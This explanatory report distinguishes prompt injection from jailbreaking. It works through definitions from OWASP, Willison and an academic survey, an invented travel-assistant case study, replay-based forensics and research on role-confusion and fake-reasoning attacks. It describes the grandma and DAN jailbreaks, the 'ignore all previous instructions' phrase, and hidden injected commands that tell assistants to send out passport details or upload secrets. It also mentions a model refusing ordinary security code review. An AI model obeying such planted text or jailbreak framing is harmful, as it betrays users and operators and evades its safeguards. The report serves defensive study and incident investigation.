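# Prompt Injection and Jailbreaks: Telling Them Apart, Defending Against Each, and Deciding Who Is Responsible

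## What the two attacks are and which rules they break

Prompt injection and jailbreaking both use text to make a large language model break its rules. A large language model is a program that takes in a passage and produces a plausible continuation, piece by piece. Companies build chatbots, email assistants and coding tools on such models. In a prompt injection, text that reaches the model overrides instructions from the application or its user. In a jailbreak, someone gets the model to produce content it was trained to refuse.

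A jailbreak and a prompt injection can produce the same forbidden output, word for word, but they break different rules, and usually different people wrote those rules. The model developer, which trains and releases the model, sets the limits that a jailbreak gets around. The instructions that an injection overrides mostly come from the application builder, who writes them for one product and connects the model to data and tools. Sometimes they come from a user, who then gets something other than what they asked for.

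### One sequence of tokens

*Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, a Learn Prompting article by Sander Schulhoff, who runs a prompt-hacking competition called HackAPrompt, gives the example of a website that recommends books to suit a visitor's personality. Its builder has written a template with one instruction, to recommend a book for the following person, and a gap for the visitor's text. The model receives the instruction and the visitor's text as one piece of text. If the visitor types a new instruction instead of describing a personality, the model has two instructions and no reliable way to tell which outranks the other.

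Commercial applications assemble more text in much the same way. The builder writes a system prompt, the instructions that the application gives the model before the user's first message. After the user's message, the application may add documents from a search, the text of an email, or results from a tool. Software labels each piece with a short marker as system, user or tool text, joins the pieces, and splits the result into tokens, the word fragments that models work on. The model computes the next token from the whole sequence, appends it, and repeats until the answer is finished. Everything it processes along the way is called the runtime context.

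The markers are only more tokens. Developers train models to heed them, so a model will usually treat a web page as material to work on, but nothing forces it to. Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and the website pastes it into its own command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed value to the database separately, so that the value can never run as a command. Language models have no clean equivalent, according to the security organisation OWASP, as cited in Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide to OWASP's list of risks.

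Research on "role confusion", which the software developer Simon Willison describes on his weblog, suggests that the markers guarantee little. The attack texts imitated the style a model associates with a particular role. One example cited a made-up policy that allowed advice on drug manufacture if the user was wearing green. When the researchers reworded the texts to sound less like the role without changing their meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A human reader would hardly notice the rewording. Models therefore seem to identify the speaker partly by style, which the attacker controls. These figures come from one dataset. Even a 10% success rate is useful to an attacker who can retry.

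### Rules in the weights and rules in the context

The refusal in the drug example comes from safety training, whereas the bookshop's rule is in the prompt. In safety training, a developer teaches a model to refuse certain requests by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until refusal becomes the likely response. This happens before release, and the weights don't change while people use the model, so a bookshop, a bank and a hobbyist with no system prompt all get the same refusals.

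A system prompt applies only where the builder puts it, and the builder can rewrite it in an afternoon without changing the model's weights. It can also hold rules that nobody would want in training, such as "recommend only titles we have in stock", which suits one shop but not the model's other users.

Developers also train models to obey a system prompt over a web page. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a systematic survey of prompt injection from the University of Southern California, lists several methods for doing this, including OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy. Both attacks therefore defeat learned behavior, but they differ in where the content of the broken rule came from. A jailbreak breaks a rule the model learned before the conversation, such as refusing to give drug recipes, while an injection breaks one that arrived with the prompt, such as "Recommend a book."

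Suppose a visitor to the bookshop's page fills the personality field with a request to forget about books and write a limerick about cheese, and the model writes one. This is direct prompt injection, because the user typed the text that overrode the application's instruction. Now suppose the visitor describes herself honestly, but the site fetches a publisher's web page where someone has hidden the same request, and the model again writes the limerick. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the text in content that the model reads. Developers don't train models to refuse limericks about cheese, so neither attack broke a trained limit.

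Suppose a developer has trained a model not to swear. A user asks the model, which has no system prompt, to play a parrot that grew up on a pirate ship, and the parrot swears. This is a jailbreak, and the only rule against swearing came from the model's training. Real jailbreaks often use role-play too. In the "grandma" exploit, the model plays a grandmother who recites the forbidden material, and the "DAN" prompt (for "Do Anything Now") casts ChatGPT as a system free of OpenAI's restrictions.

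### A notation, and a ranking of who may instruct the model

Damianakis and Psounis write the context as

$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$$

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message, and *d* the data, which may include retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, messages from other agents and stored memories. The model is supposed to follow *s* and *u* and to treat *d* purely as material. An attacker has a text *x*, a string of *k* tokens from the vocabulary *V*, and works it into the context by some transformation $\mathcal{T}(C, x)$. If *x* goes into *u*, the injection is direct. If it goes into one of the segments of *d*, it is indirect. The attack succeeds when the model treats *x* as an instruction of high authority and gives a response *R* that violates the policy in *s* or the original intent of *u*. The attacker's problem is then to find

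$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \; \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))}\left[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R, O) = \mathrm{True}\right]$$

The attacker looks among all strings of that length for one that brings the chance of a response meeting the objective *O* close to the highest possible. The formula uses a probability because models sample their output, so the same input can fail once and work the next time. JUDGE is a fixed yes-or-no check on whether the response achieves *O* in violation of the runtime policy. In the bookshop example, *s* is the instruction to recommend a book, *O* is a limerick about cheese, and *x* is whatever wording gets the model to write one.

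Damianakis and Psounis estimate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>250</sup> candidate strings for an attack 50 tokens long, so no builder can list the bad inputs and block them one by one.

The condition about *s* and *u* means that direct injection can only attack the application's instructions, because a user who is the attacker cannot violate their own intent in *u*. Indirect injection can work against the application, the user or both. If *s* is empty, a user acting alone has no instruction to override, so the parrot request does not meet the definition of an injection, even if it begins with "ignore all previous instructions".

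The same survey ranks the channels that feed the context by how much authority each should have. The table below uses its tiers and channels, and the last column applies its rule that jailbreaks target the top tier and injections target the tiers below it.

| Authority | What belongs there | Attack on its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The model developer's hard rules and safety training | Jailbreak |
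| Full | System prompt of the platform or model provider | Prompt injection |
| High | The application builder's prompt; the formats in which the model calls tools | Prompt injection |
| Medium | The user's messages and personal settings | Prompt injection, normally indirect |
| Low or none | The model's own earlier replies and working notes (vendors differ) | Little or nothing here to override |
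| None | Tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, messages from sub-agents, automatic memories, uploaded files, text quoted inside a user's message | Nothing to override; indirect injections start here |

Text from a lower channel must not by default override an instruction from a higher one, however official the text sounds. Damianakis and Psounis distil this principle, which underlies the ranking, from OpenAI's published Model Spec. A prompt injection violates the principle somewhere below the top row.

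Text quoted inside a user's message has no authority, although the user's own words have a good deal. Someone who pastes a suspicious email into a chat and asks for a summary has put untrusted content, text by a person with no right to instruct the model, into a trusted channel. If the model follows instructions in the email, the injection is indirect in the sense that matters for responsibility, since the user was its victim. A model developer can have rules in two places, as the second row shows. A provider that runs its own chatbot writes a system prompt for it, and an attack that overrides this prompt is an injection even though the company that trained the model wrote it.

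"Absolute" describes how the channels should rank, not how well the top row holds in practice, since jailbreaks do succeed. The table summarises several vendors' documents and is not a standard. Those documents differ on how to treat the model's own earlier replies. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, the tools' descriptions of themselves are untrusted by default.

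### Where the terms came from

According to the short history in Learn Prompting, Riley Goodside first publicised prompt injection in 2022, and Willison named it. The name is an analogy with SQL injection, which also results from combining untrusted text with one's own. The company Preamble had discovered prompt injection independently but did not publish it at first. Kai Greshake introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023. In his blog series *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) links to his own post of 12 September 2022 as the start of the discussion.

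People soon used "prompt injection" for nearly any hostile prompt. On 5 March 2024, Willison (2024) published "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", which opens with the complaint that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean "jailbreaking". Schulhoff had been one of them. He had thought of injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and of jailbreaking as the special case in which the bad thing violates a company's terms of service. When he wrote the HackAPrompt paper, he looked for agreed definitions and found none. An argument on X later changed his mind. It began when Goodside showed an attack in invisible text and Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker, asked whether it counted as prompt injection.

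### Three definitions that do not agree

Willison distinguishes the two attacks by how the prompt was built. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his wording. Injection works by joining untrusted user input to a trusted prompt from the application's developer, while jailbreaking attempts to subvert the safety filters inside the model. In his words, "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection". The test is strict, and anyone who can see the assembled prompt can easily apply it.

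The wording treats the user as the untrusted party, which fits the bookshop but fits an email assistant poorly, since there the user is the victim. Willison's own usage has since changed to cover such cases. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described prompt injections as malicious instructions that attackers hide in websites, emails or other sources, and Willison called that a good one-sentence explanation. Prompt injection still requires trusted and untrusted text to be combined, but the trusted text may be the user's.

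OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for programmers, defines prompt injection more broadly. The first entry in its 2025 list of risks, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, applies the term whenever prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which includes the swearing parrot. According to the programming site Real Python, the entry also classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely.

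OWASP (2026) replaced its 2025 list with a new edition on 3 August 2026, keeping prompt injection in first place. Respan and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) both give the new definition as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application developer did not intend. According to Respan, the definition still includes jailbreaking, as the subset of direct injection in which the attacker targets the safety protocols.

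The subset claim fits the new definition poorly. If an application developer writes a jailbreak into the system prompt to sell access to a model without its refusals, the model does what the developer intended. No prompt injection has occurred by OWASP's definition, yet the model's trained limits have failed. Jailbreak wording can also reach the model indirectly, through a web page, and a category that places jailbreaks under direct injection has no obvious place for that case.

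Damianakis and Psounis hold that the two attacks overlap but that neither contains the other. They define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and its goal, the content that training guards. They define an injection by its method, overriding *s* or *u*. Because these definitions use different criteria, an attack can meet both or only one. Extracting a confidential system prompt, getting a support bot to recommend a competitor and making a translation tool write code are injections that break only the application's rules. The grandma exploit, sent to a model with no system prompt, is only a jailbreak. Attacks that override an application's instructions to reach content the model was trained to withhold are both. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* similarly treats the two as distinct techniques that can each enable the other.

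OWASP's grouping has some merit, since both attacks steer a model with crafted input and one heading makes a shorter list. The attacks also share techniques. Damianakis and Psounis leave pure jailbreak benchmarks out of their collection of 444,498 attack instructions, because a bare list of toxic requests has no instructions to override. But they keep personas and the suppression of refusals, which began in jailbreak research and also appear in injections. An attack's wording is therefore weak evidence of which kind it is. The grouping causes a practical problem for buyers, however. In *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, Pillar Security complains of products marketed as "prompt injection protection" without specifying whether that covers jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or some mixture. Pillar sells security products itself, but a buyer who has only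 OWASP's heading to go by cannot tell which of these a product covers.

The definition of prompt injection also affects how many incidents are counted. For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. These incidents made up a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a vote of practitioners made up the rest. By incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to organisations defending against it so hard that few clean cases become public. That may be right, but the count cannot confirm it. An analyst who filed jailbreaks separately would count even fewer prompt injections in the same records.

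Other reference works do not settle the matter. The vendor Pillar reads MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, as also classing jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and cites the identifier AML.T0054. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. They find that ATLAS, OWASP's lists and the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST each divide the attacks along a different axis and share little beyond the split between direct and indirect. OWASP's new edition maps its entries to both of the others, which makes them easier to look up, but the categories still don't match.

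The overlapping definitions are the most useful of the three for finding the cause of a failure. With them, an investigator can ask separately whether text overrode an instruction in the context and whether the model produced something it was trained to refuse, and both can be true of the same incident. OWASP's heading combines the two questions. Willison's test covers only the first, and the second falls under his definition of jailbreaking.

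### Why "training-level" does not mean an attack on training

The limits that a jailbreak gets around, sometimes called "training-level", come from training, but the attack happens during use and leaves the weights unchanged, so the same model refuses again in a fresh conversation. Training-time attacks do change the weights. In data poisoning, someone plants material in the data from which a model learns, perhaps so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears. In malicious fine-tuning, someone with access to the weights trains the model further to remove its refusals. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a training company's guide, describes the harm in such cases as baked in rather than injected at runtime, and the remedy is to recheck the data, retrain or replace the model. OWASP lists these attacks under a separate heading, Data and Model Poisoning, which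 now includes fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour. The heading also covers tampering with the documents that an application retrieves, which doesn't alter the weights. If a planted document carries instructions that the model then follows, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. An injection that gets saved into an assistant's long-term memory also leaves the weights unchanged, but it can affect every later session and look like a corrupted model until someone clears the memory.

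## Finding out which attack caused a policy violation

The two attacks are easy to tell apart when the whole context is visible. After a real failure, people usually see only what the assistant wrote or did, which isn't enough to identify the attack.

Take an invented travel company. Its assistant chats with customers, reads the company's email for the staff, opens web pages, looks up bookings, and issues refunds and discount codes. The system prompt caps discounts at 10%, forbids sending customer records to outsiders, and tells the assistant to sign every reply "The Travel Desk". It doesn't confine the assistant to travel, because customers also ask about the weather and their children's homework. Four things go wrong in one week:

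- Case A: a customer asks for bomb-making instructions, wrapped in a story about a retired chemist, and gets them.
- Case B: a customer claims to be from head office, says the discount cap is off today, and gets a code for 80% off.
- Case C: a clerk asks for a summary of the morning's email. A message from a hotel that supplies rooms contains a line asking for customers' passport details at an outside address, and the assistant sends them.
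- Case D: a customer asks about ferries to a Greek island. The assistant opens a ferry page in which a stranger has hidden the chemist story, and it shows the customer the bomb-making instructions.

The replies in cases A and D could match word for word. A filter that checks only outputs would flag both, and a company that bans the user each time would ban an attacker in case A and a victim in case D.

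Cases B and C are harder to spot because the assistant issues discount codes and sends email every day. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for agents, which are models that act through tools. An email an agent is about to send may carry out the user's request, or it may result from an instruction in a document the agent has just read.

Case D has a real counterpart. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, using calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The results included toxic content produced for a user who had only asked about ordinary things such as emails or meetings. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, and Google has since added defences.

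### Whose rule, whose text, and by what right

Based on the definitions of the two attacks, an investigator can ask, in order, whose rule the assistant broke, who wrote the text that caused the violation, and whether that person had the right to give that instruction.

The system prompt is the first place to look for the broken rule. It contains the discount cap and the ban on sending out records, so the assistant broke the builder's rules in cases B and C. It doesn't mention bombs, so in cases A and D the assistant broke a limit from safety training. If the builder had written "travel questions only", the customer in case A would have overridden that instruction too, and the incident would count as both prompt injection and a jailbreak.

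A trained limit is harder to look up, because users see it only as a tendency to refuse. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, one of them Claude Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, the government believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), the testers asked Fable 5 to review some code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and manually turned the output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. The dispute was about where the limit lay. A refusal alone doesn't settle that, so an investigator also needs the developer's published policy.

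Before asking who wrote the text that caused the violation, the investigator should check that text in the context did cause it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists prompt injection and jailbreaks as separate root causes, alongside poisoned training data, corrupted document stores, and a model that has drifted or been swapped. It also includes the null hypothesis that a model working normally produced something harmful without being attacked. For example, the travel assistant might misread a fare table and refund a customer twice, breaking a rule without an attacker.

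Several research tools search a long context for the passage that led to a bad output. *TracLLM* (2025) starts from an answer already known to be wrong and looks for the texts that led the model to it. It can also find the texts that support a correct answer, so it measures a text's influence, not whether the text is malicious. *AttnTrace* (2025) covers both injected instructions and corrupted knowledge, meaning planted text that leads to a wrong answer. For example, if a web page falsely states that a ferry line has closed and the assistant refunds a ticket because of it, the page caused the refund even though it contained no instructions. The assistant was still following its own instructions, but using false information.

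An injection may come from several accounts. In a test of *PromptLocate* (2025), the attacker split an injection across three consecutive fake product reviews so that a model summarising the reviews would answer "poor quality". Each review belonged to a user, so finding the contaminated reviews also identified the accounts. In case C, the hotel may have written the line itself, or someone may have broken into its mailbox. To classify the attack, the investigator only needs to know that neither the builder nor the clerk wrote the line.

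The question about rights is whether the person was entitled to give that particular instruction, since most people in these cases may give some instructions. The customer in case B may ask for a discount, and the assistant may give 10%, but the customer has no right to lift the cap. In the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis draw from vendors' documents, the developer's hard rules outrank everyone else in the conversation, so even the builder couldn't have authorised case A. If the person did have the right, there was no attack. If the clerk in case C had been entitled to send out the passport details and had asked for that, the company might still regret the result, but the cause would be a bad instruction rather than an injection.

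| Case | Rule broken | Who wrote the causal text | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer's trained limit | The customer | Jailbreak |
| B | The builder's discount cap | The customer | Direct prompt injection |
| C | The builder's ban on sending out records, and the clerk's request for a summary | Someone using the hotel's address | Indirect prompt injection |
| D | The developer's trained limit, and the customer's request for ferry times | The stranger who altered the page | Indirect prompt injection carrying a jailbreak |

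### Replaying the incident

An investigator who only reads the record may identify the wrong cause, because a suspicious passage may have had no effect on the model. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence that checks what drove each tool call, warns that attackers can easily manipulate attributions based on what seems plausible. A more direct test is to change one part of the context, run the model again, and see whether the violation recurs.

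The three replays below are derived from the definitions and are not an established standard. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe even their own, broader workflow as a scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated across a body of real investigations. All three replays need a baseline, so the investigator first reruns the recorded context unchanged. If the violation never recurs, there is nothing to compare the replays against.

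In the bare-model replay, the investigator sends the causal text to the same model without the system prompt, tools or documents, then sends the same request in plain words for comparison. If the model refuses the plain request but grants it when it comes in the causal text, that text gets past a trained limit by itself. If the model grants both, there was probably no trained limit to get past. Case B would have this second result, because without the system prompt there is no discount cap and the model will make up a code for anyone. A company's chat site doesn't give access to a bare model, because the company adds its own system prompt.

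In the removal replay, the investigator runs the full application with the user's request intact and the suspect passage removed. The rest of the page stays, because removing the whole ferry page might change the assistant's behavior for unrelated reasons. If the violation disappears, the passage was a cause. In cases A and B, the customer wrote the suspect text, so the investigator removes the chemist story or the claim about head office and leaves the plain request.

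*AgentSentry* does something similar while an agent is running. After a tool returns content, it restores a saved copy of the agent's state and reruns the next step under four conditions that vary only the user's input and the returned content. It doesn't execute the tool calls these reruns produce. An investigator should take the same precaution, since executing them in a replay of case C would send the passport details out a second time. Zhang and colleagues assume an honest user, so their method is a precedent only for cases C and D.

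The harmless-request replay keeps the passage's position and framing but replaces its dangerous request with a harmless one unrelated to the user's task, such as ending the answer with a limerick about cheese. If the limerick appears, the application follows instructions in web pages. The request has to be harmless because, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out, a model can resist an injection in two ways. It may recognise that the text came from a tool and has no authority, or it may only recognise a familiar attack. A model that refuses a page's request for passwords could have done either, but if it then writes the limerick, it had only recognised the attack.

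### Case D in numbers

Suppose the travel company runs each version of case D 20 times and gets these invented counts:

| What the company runs | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded context, unchanged | Bomb-making instructions | 13 of 20 |
| Bare model, plain request | Bomb-making instructions | 0 of 20 |
| Bare model, hidden text from the ferry page | Bomb-making instructions | 11 of 20 |
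| Application, hidden text cut out | Bomb-making instructions | 0 of 20 |
| Application, limerick request in the same place | A limerick | 17 of 20 |

The model always refuses the plain request but complies about half the time when the request comes with the chemist story, even outside the application, so the story works as a jailbreak. Removing the story from the page stops the violation, so the page was a cause. The limericks show that the application also follows other commands from that page. Case D is therefore both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. Either stronger refusals or stopping the assistant from obeying web pages would have protected this customer. With only stronger refusals, though, a command on the page could still trigger a refund. If the assistant only stopped obeying web pages, someone who typed the chemist story into the chat could still get the instructions.

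If the bare model had refused the hidden text all 20 times and the other results were the same, the page would still be the source and the output would still break a trained limit. But the story would have worked only because of something in the application, such as its position in a tool result or a line in the system prompt telling the assistant never to disappoint a customer. If the only different result had been a missing limerick, the framing might be at fault, because a story about a chemist gives no reason to write about cheese. The investigator should adapt the story to the new request and try again before deciding that the page has no authority.

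If bomb-making instructions kept appearing after the company removed the passage, the company would next suspect the customer's message, a saved memory, another document or the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial firm whose assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm finds that a suspect entry in its document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own. The model's provider, which can inspect the training data, links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm couldn't have found those examples by replaying prompts, because it had no access to the data.

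Running each version once would prove very little, because a model samples its output and can respond differently to the same context. In case D, the recorded context did not reproduce the violation in 7 of 20 runs, so an investigator who ran it once would have had about a 35% chance of seeing no violation. A single comparison can also suggest that a passage caused the violation when it had no effect. If the assistant broke the rule 65% of the time with or without the passage, there would still be about a 23% chance (0.65 × 0.35) of seeing a violation in the run with the passage and none in the run without it.

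Twenty runs of each make that kind of accident very unlikely. If the passage made no difference, the 13 violations would be scattered at random over the 40 runs, and the chance that all of them fell among the 20 with the passage would be

$$\binom{20}{13} \Big/ \binom{40}{13} \approx \frac{1}{155{,}000}$$

Zero violations in 20 runs doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no violations in 20 runs is $(1-p)^{20}$, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. The company can say that the passage was the main cause of this violation, but not that the assistant never gives out such instructions without it.

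More runs don't help if the replay differs from the incident in a way nobody recorded. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list what a replay can depend on, including the model version, the sampling settings, the random seed, the state of the document store and tools, and which model the provider routed the request to. A provider may also update a model without announcing it, in which case twenty runs would test the updated model instead of the one that failed.

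### Cases where the labels are hard to apply

Suppose the builder adds a line to the system prompt forbidding advice on medicines for altitude sickness, and a customer gets the model to give it anyway. Many people would call this a jailbreak because the rule is about safety. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) would also count it as one, since it describes jailbreaking as getting a model to use abilities that it withholds because of its training or the application's system prompt. Both kinds of restriction are much alike for an attacker, because in each case the model could comply but declines to.

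If a customer gets the model to answer a question about medicines that the builder's prompt forbids, the attack is a direct prompt injection by the definitions used here, because the rule came from the builder's prompt. The investigator can check this by replaying the plain question on the model without that prompt. If the model answers 20 times out of 20, it has no trained limit on the subject and its developer has nothing to repair. If it refuses 8 times out of 20, training discourages the answer without reliably preventing it. The investigator should then report the counts, since neither "prompt injection" nor "jailbreak" fits well. A builder's prompt may also forbid something the developer has already trained the model to refuse, and a customer who gets past both limits has carried out both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

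Direct injection is also hard to identify because users are supposed to instruct the assistant. Nassi and colleagues list forcing a chatbot to give discounts as an example of direct injection, and case B fits because the customer claimed authority he lacked and got the assistant to ignore a written cap. If the prompt had instead told the assistant to use its judgement about discounts, a customer who haggled well would not have overridden any instruction, and the builder would need to rewrite a vague rule. If the prompt had allowed larger discounts after a bereavement and the customer had made one up, that would be fraud. The assistant would have applied its rule correctly to a false claim, and a human clerk could have been fooled too.

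The harmless-request replay needs a change for case B, because customers are allowed to ask this assistant for a limerick. The test request must be harmless but still violate the system prompt. The investigator could keep the claim about head office and ask the assistant to sign its reply "The Cheese Desk". If the assistant uses that signature in most runs, a customer can override the prompt fairly generally. If it keeps the proper signature but still gives 80% off, the weakness is probably in how the builder worded the discount rule.

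Brodt and colleagues divide combined attacks such as case D into two steps. Prompt injection gets the attacker's text into the context, and jailbreaking then removes a limit that would have stopped the model from acting on it. They add that injection alone may be enough when the text asks for something the model would do anyway, as in case C. They consider an injection complete once the text is in the context, even if the model ignores it, while Damianakis and Psounis require the text to override an instruction. If the assistant read hidden orders on a ferry page and disregarded them, Brodt and colleagues would count a completed injection, and Damianakis and Psounis only an attempted one. Investigators who use different definitions could therefore count different numbers of injections in the same logs.

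### Role confusion and the shared weakness

In case D, the same hidden text overrode both a trained limit and the customer's request, which raises the question of whether the two kinds of attack are separate. Ye and colleagues trace many attacks of both kinds to role confusion, in which a model infers a passage's role from its style rather than its markers.

Their main attack imitates a model's chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers. A helper model wrote fake notes in the target's style, concluding that policy allowed the request. The researchers put these notes next to a harmful request in the user's message and sent each message once. They tested six OpenAI models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4% of the time. With the fake notes, the success rate was above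 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models and between 17% and 52% on three GPT-5 models.

The quality of the argument made little difference to the success rate, which averaged 60% for absurd grounds, such as the user's lucky coin, and 63% for plausible ones. Style mattered much more, as shown by the drop from 61% to 10% already described, when these notes were reworded in ordinary prose. Turning the clipped, fragmentary sentences into standard ones was enough to lower the rate to 26%, and replacing the phrase "The user" lowered it to 42%.

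By this report's definitions, the fall from 61% to 10% is a result about jailbreaks. The benchmark tests trained refusals, and the closed models ran without a system prompt, so the attack had no application instruction to override. The paper calls the attack prompt injection because it defines injection as low-privilege text taking on the authority of a higher role, and it counts the model's own reasoning as one. Willison calls the same attacks jailbreaks.

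Two further experiments do concern injection in the narrower sense. In the first, the researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked 0 to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. With fake reasoning added, it worked 56 to 70% of the time. The second experiment kept the command fixed and varied the words around it, using 212 templates. Some of the templates declared that the following text came from the user.

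The researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to measure how strongly the model represented the command as user text. They had trained the probe on neutral web text placed inside each role's markers in turn, so that it could learn only the effect of the markers. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest probe scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

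It is less certain whether role confusion causes the attacks to succeed. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them), repeated the main experiments on one model with 16 harmful prompts and got results in the same direction. He then changed the model's activations to see whether shifting the probe's reading of role would change the model's behaviour. One method was too weak to change behaviour even along a direction chosen for that purpose. The other did change it, but so did random disturbances of the same size. Mogford concluded that the probe might be measuring what makes the attacks succeed, or only something correlated with it.

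One of the paper's authors replied that the experiment with the fixed command, where only the surrounding template varied, is the stronger evidence. The author conceded that a confounding cause is harder to rule out in the restyling experiment, because rewording changes many things at once. The restyling result does show that wording matters a great deal, but the template result seems to be better evidence that role confusion is the reason. The success rates are also dated. In an extended write-up from June 2026, Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models can mostly resist the fake-reasoning attack, apparently by learning to distrust their own reasoning rather than by perceiving roles correctly.

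If the theory is right, it weakens one reason for separating the attacks, which is that they exploit different faults in the model. They would still be separate problems, though. A model that always identified who had written each passage would ignore the hotel's line in case C. In case A, it would correctly attribute the chemist story to the customer, who is entitled to ask for stories, so only safety training could stop it from answering. If a developer perfected the model's refusals instead, case A would fail, but case C would still work because the model should send an email when the right person asks.

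A shared weakness helps explain how both attacks succeed, and fixing it may reduce both. But we still need to know whose rule the assistant broke and who had the right to give the instruction, because those answers determine who has to act on the result.

### The logs that diagnosis depends on

The replays are possible only if the company saved the right records before the incident. The most important is the assembled context, the exact text that the model received. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it as the second fastest to vanish of nine kinds of evidence, after the contents of the processor's memory. Unless someone logs it, it is usually lost when the request ends. A chat transcript is a poor substitute. In case D, it would show a question about ferries and a reply about bombs, but not the hidden text.

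For these four cases the travel company would need to keep:

- the assembled context for each call to the model, character for character, with the source of every segment;
- the version of the system prompt in force at the time;
- copies of the web pages, emails and documents as the assistant read them, and any saved memories it used;
- every tool call, with its arguments, its result and the time;
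- the model's name and version, the sampling settings, and the random seed if the provider exposes it;
- which user or member of staff was in the session.

The source labels show who wrote the text. *CausalArmor* (2026), another defence for agents, divides the context into the user's request, trusted material such as the system prompt and tool descriptions, and untrusted spans, one for each tool result. An investigator can remove one web page from a log divided this way without changing the rest. Text that a user pastes from elsewhere would still be labelled as the user's, so someone has to read those messages.

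The exact characters matter because models respond to small differences in style. Ye and colleagues found that in gpt-oss-20b, the word "The" with no space before it strongly raised the probe's score for a passage being the model's own reasoning, but the same word after a space did not. If a log tidies spacing or strips invisible characters, an attack that worked could fail in every replay.

The company must store some data it can't read, such as the encrypted reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return to applications, which can send it back in later calls. Willison describes research in which researchers got a model to think about uploading data to a remote server, then fed its encrypted reasoning to another model. The second model was much more likely to follow an instruction that arrived this way. The providers have since blocked the attack, but an investigator still needs the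 encrypted reasoning because a replay without it gives the model a different context.

The model version is the weakest part of the record because the company can log the name the provider reports but usually can't verify that it still refers to the same model a month later. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to issue a verifiable, timestamped record linking each output to the model version, configuration and retrieved material that produced it, a capability they say the field still lacks. Until providers offer one, the company should run its replays soon after the incident and note the date of each. The logs will also contain the passport details from case C, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the customer records.

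## Making the model harder to jailbreak

The travel assistant in case A would probably have refused a plain request for bomb-making instructions. It answered because the request was part of a story about a retired chemist. Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse requests that resemble its training examples, but doesn't guarantee that it will refuse one that looks different.

### Why safety training fails

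*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks work, and researchers still use both. One is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with the other two aims. For example, the attacker asks for something harmful and tells the model to begin its answer enthusiastically. The opening is harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes it. A refusal would be a very unlikely continuation of that opening, so the model answers the request. In the paper's tests, the attack stopped working on GPT-4 when the enthusiastic opening was replaced with a plain greeting.

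Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a vast range of text, but its safety training covers much less. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned to read Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, and would answer harmful requests written in it. Their safety training probably contained few or no such requests. Translation, ciphers, synonyms and unusual output formats can exploit the same gap.

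Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on both ideas with 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety testing and 317 that GPT-4 had generated. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the developers. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, so its training had helped with requests in general but failed against these attacks. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy. The models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

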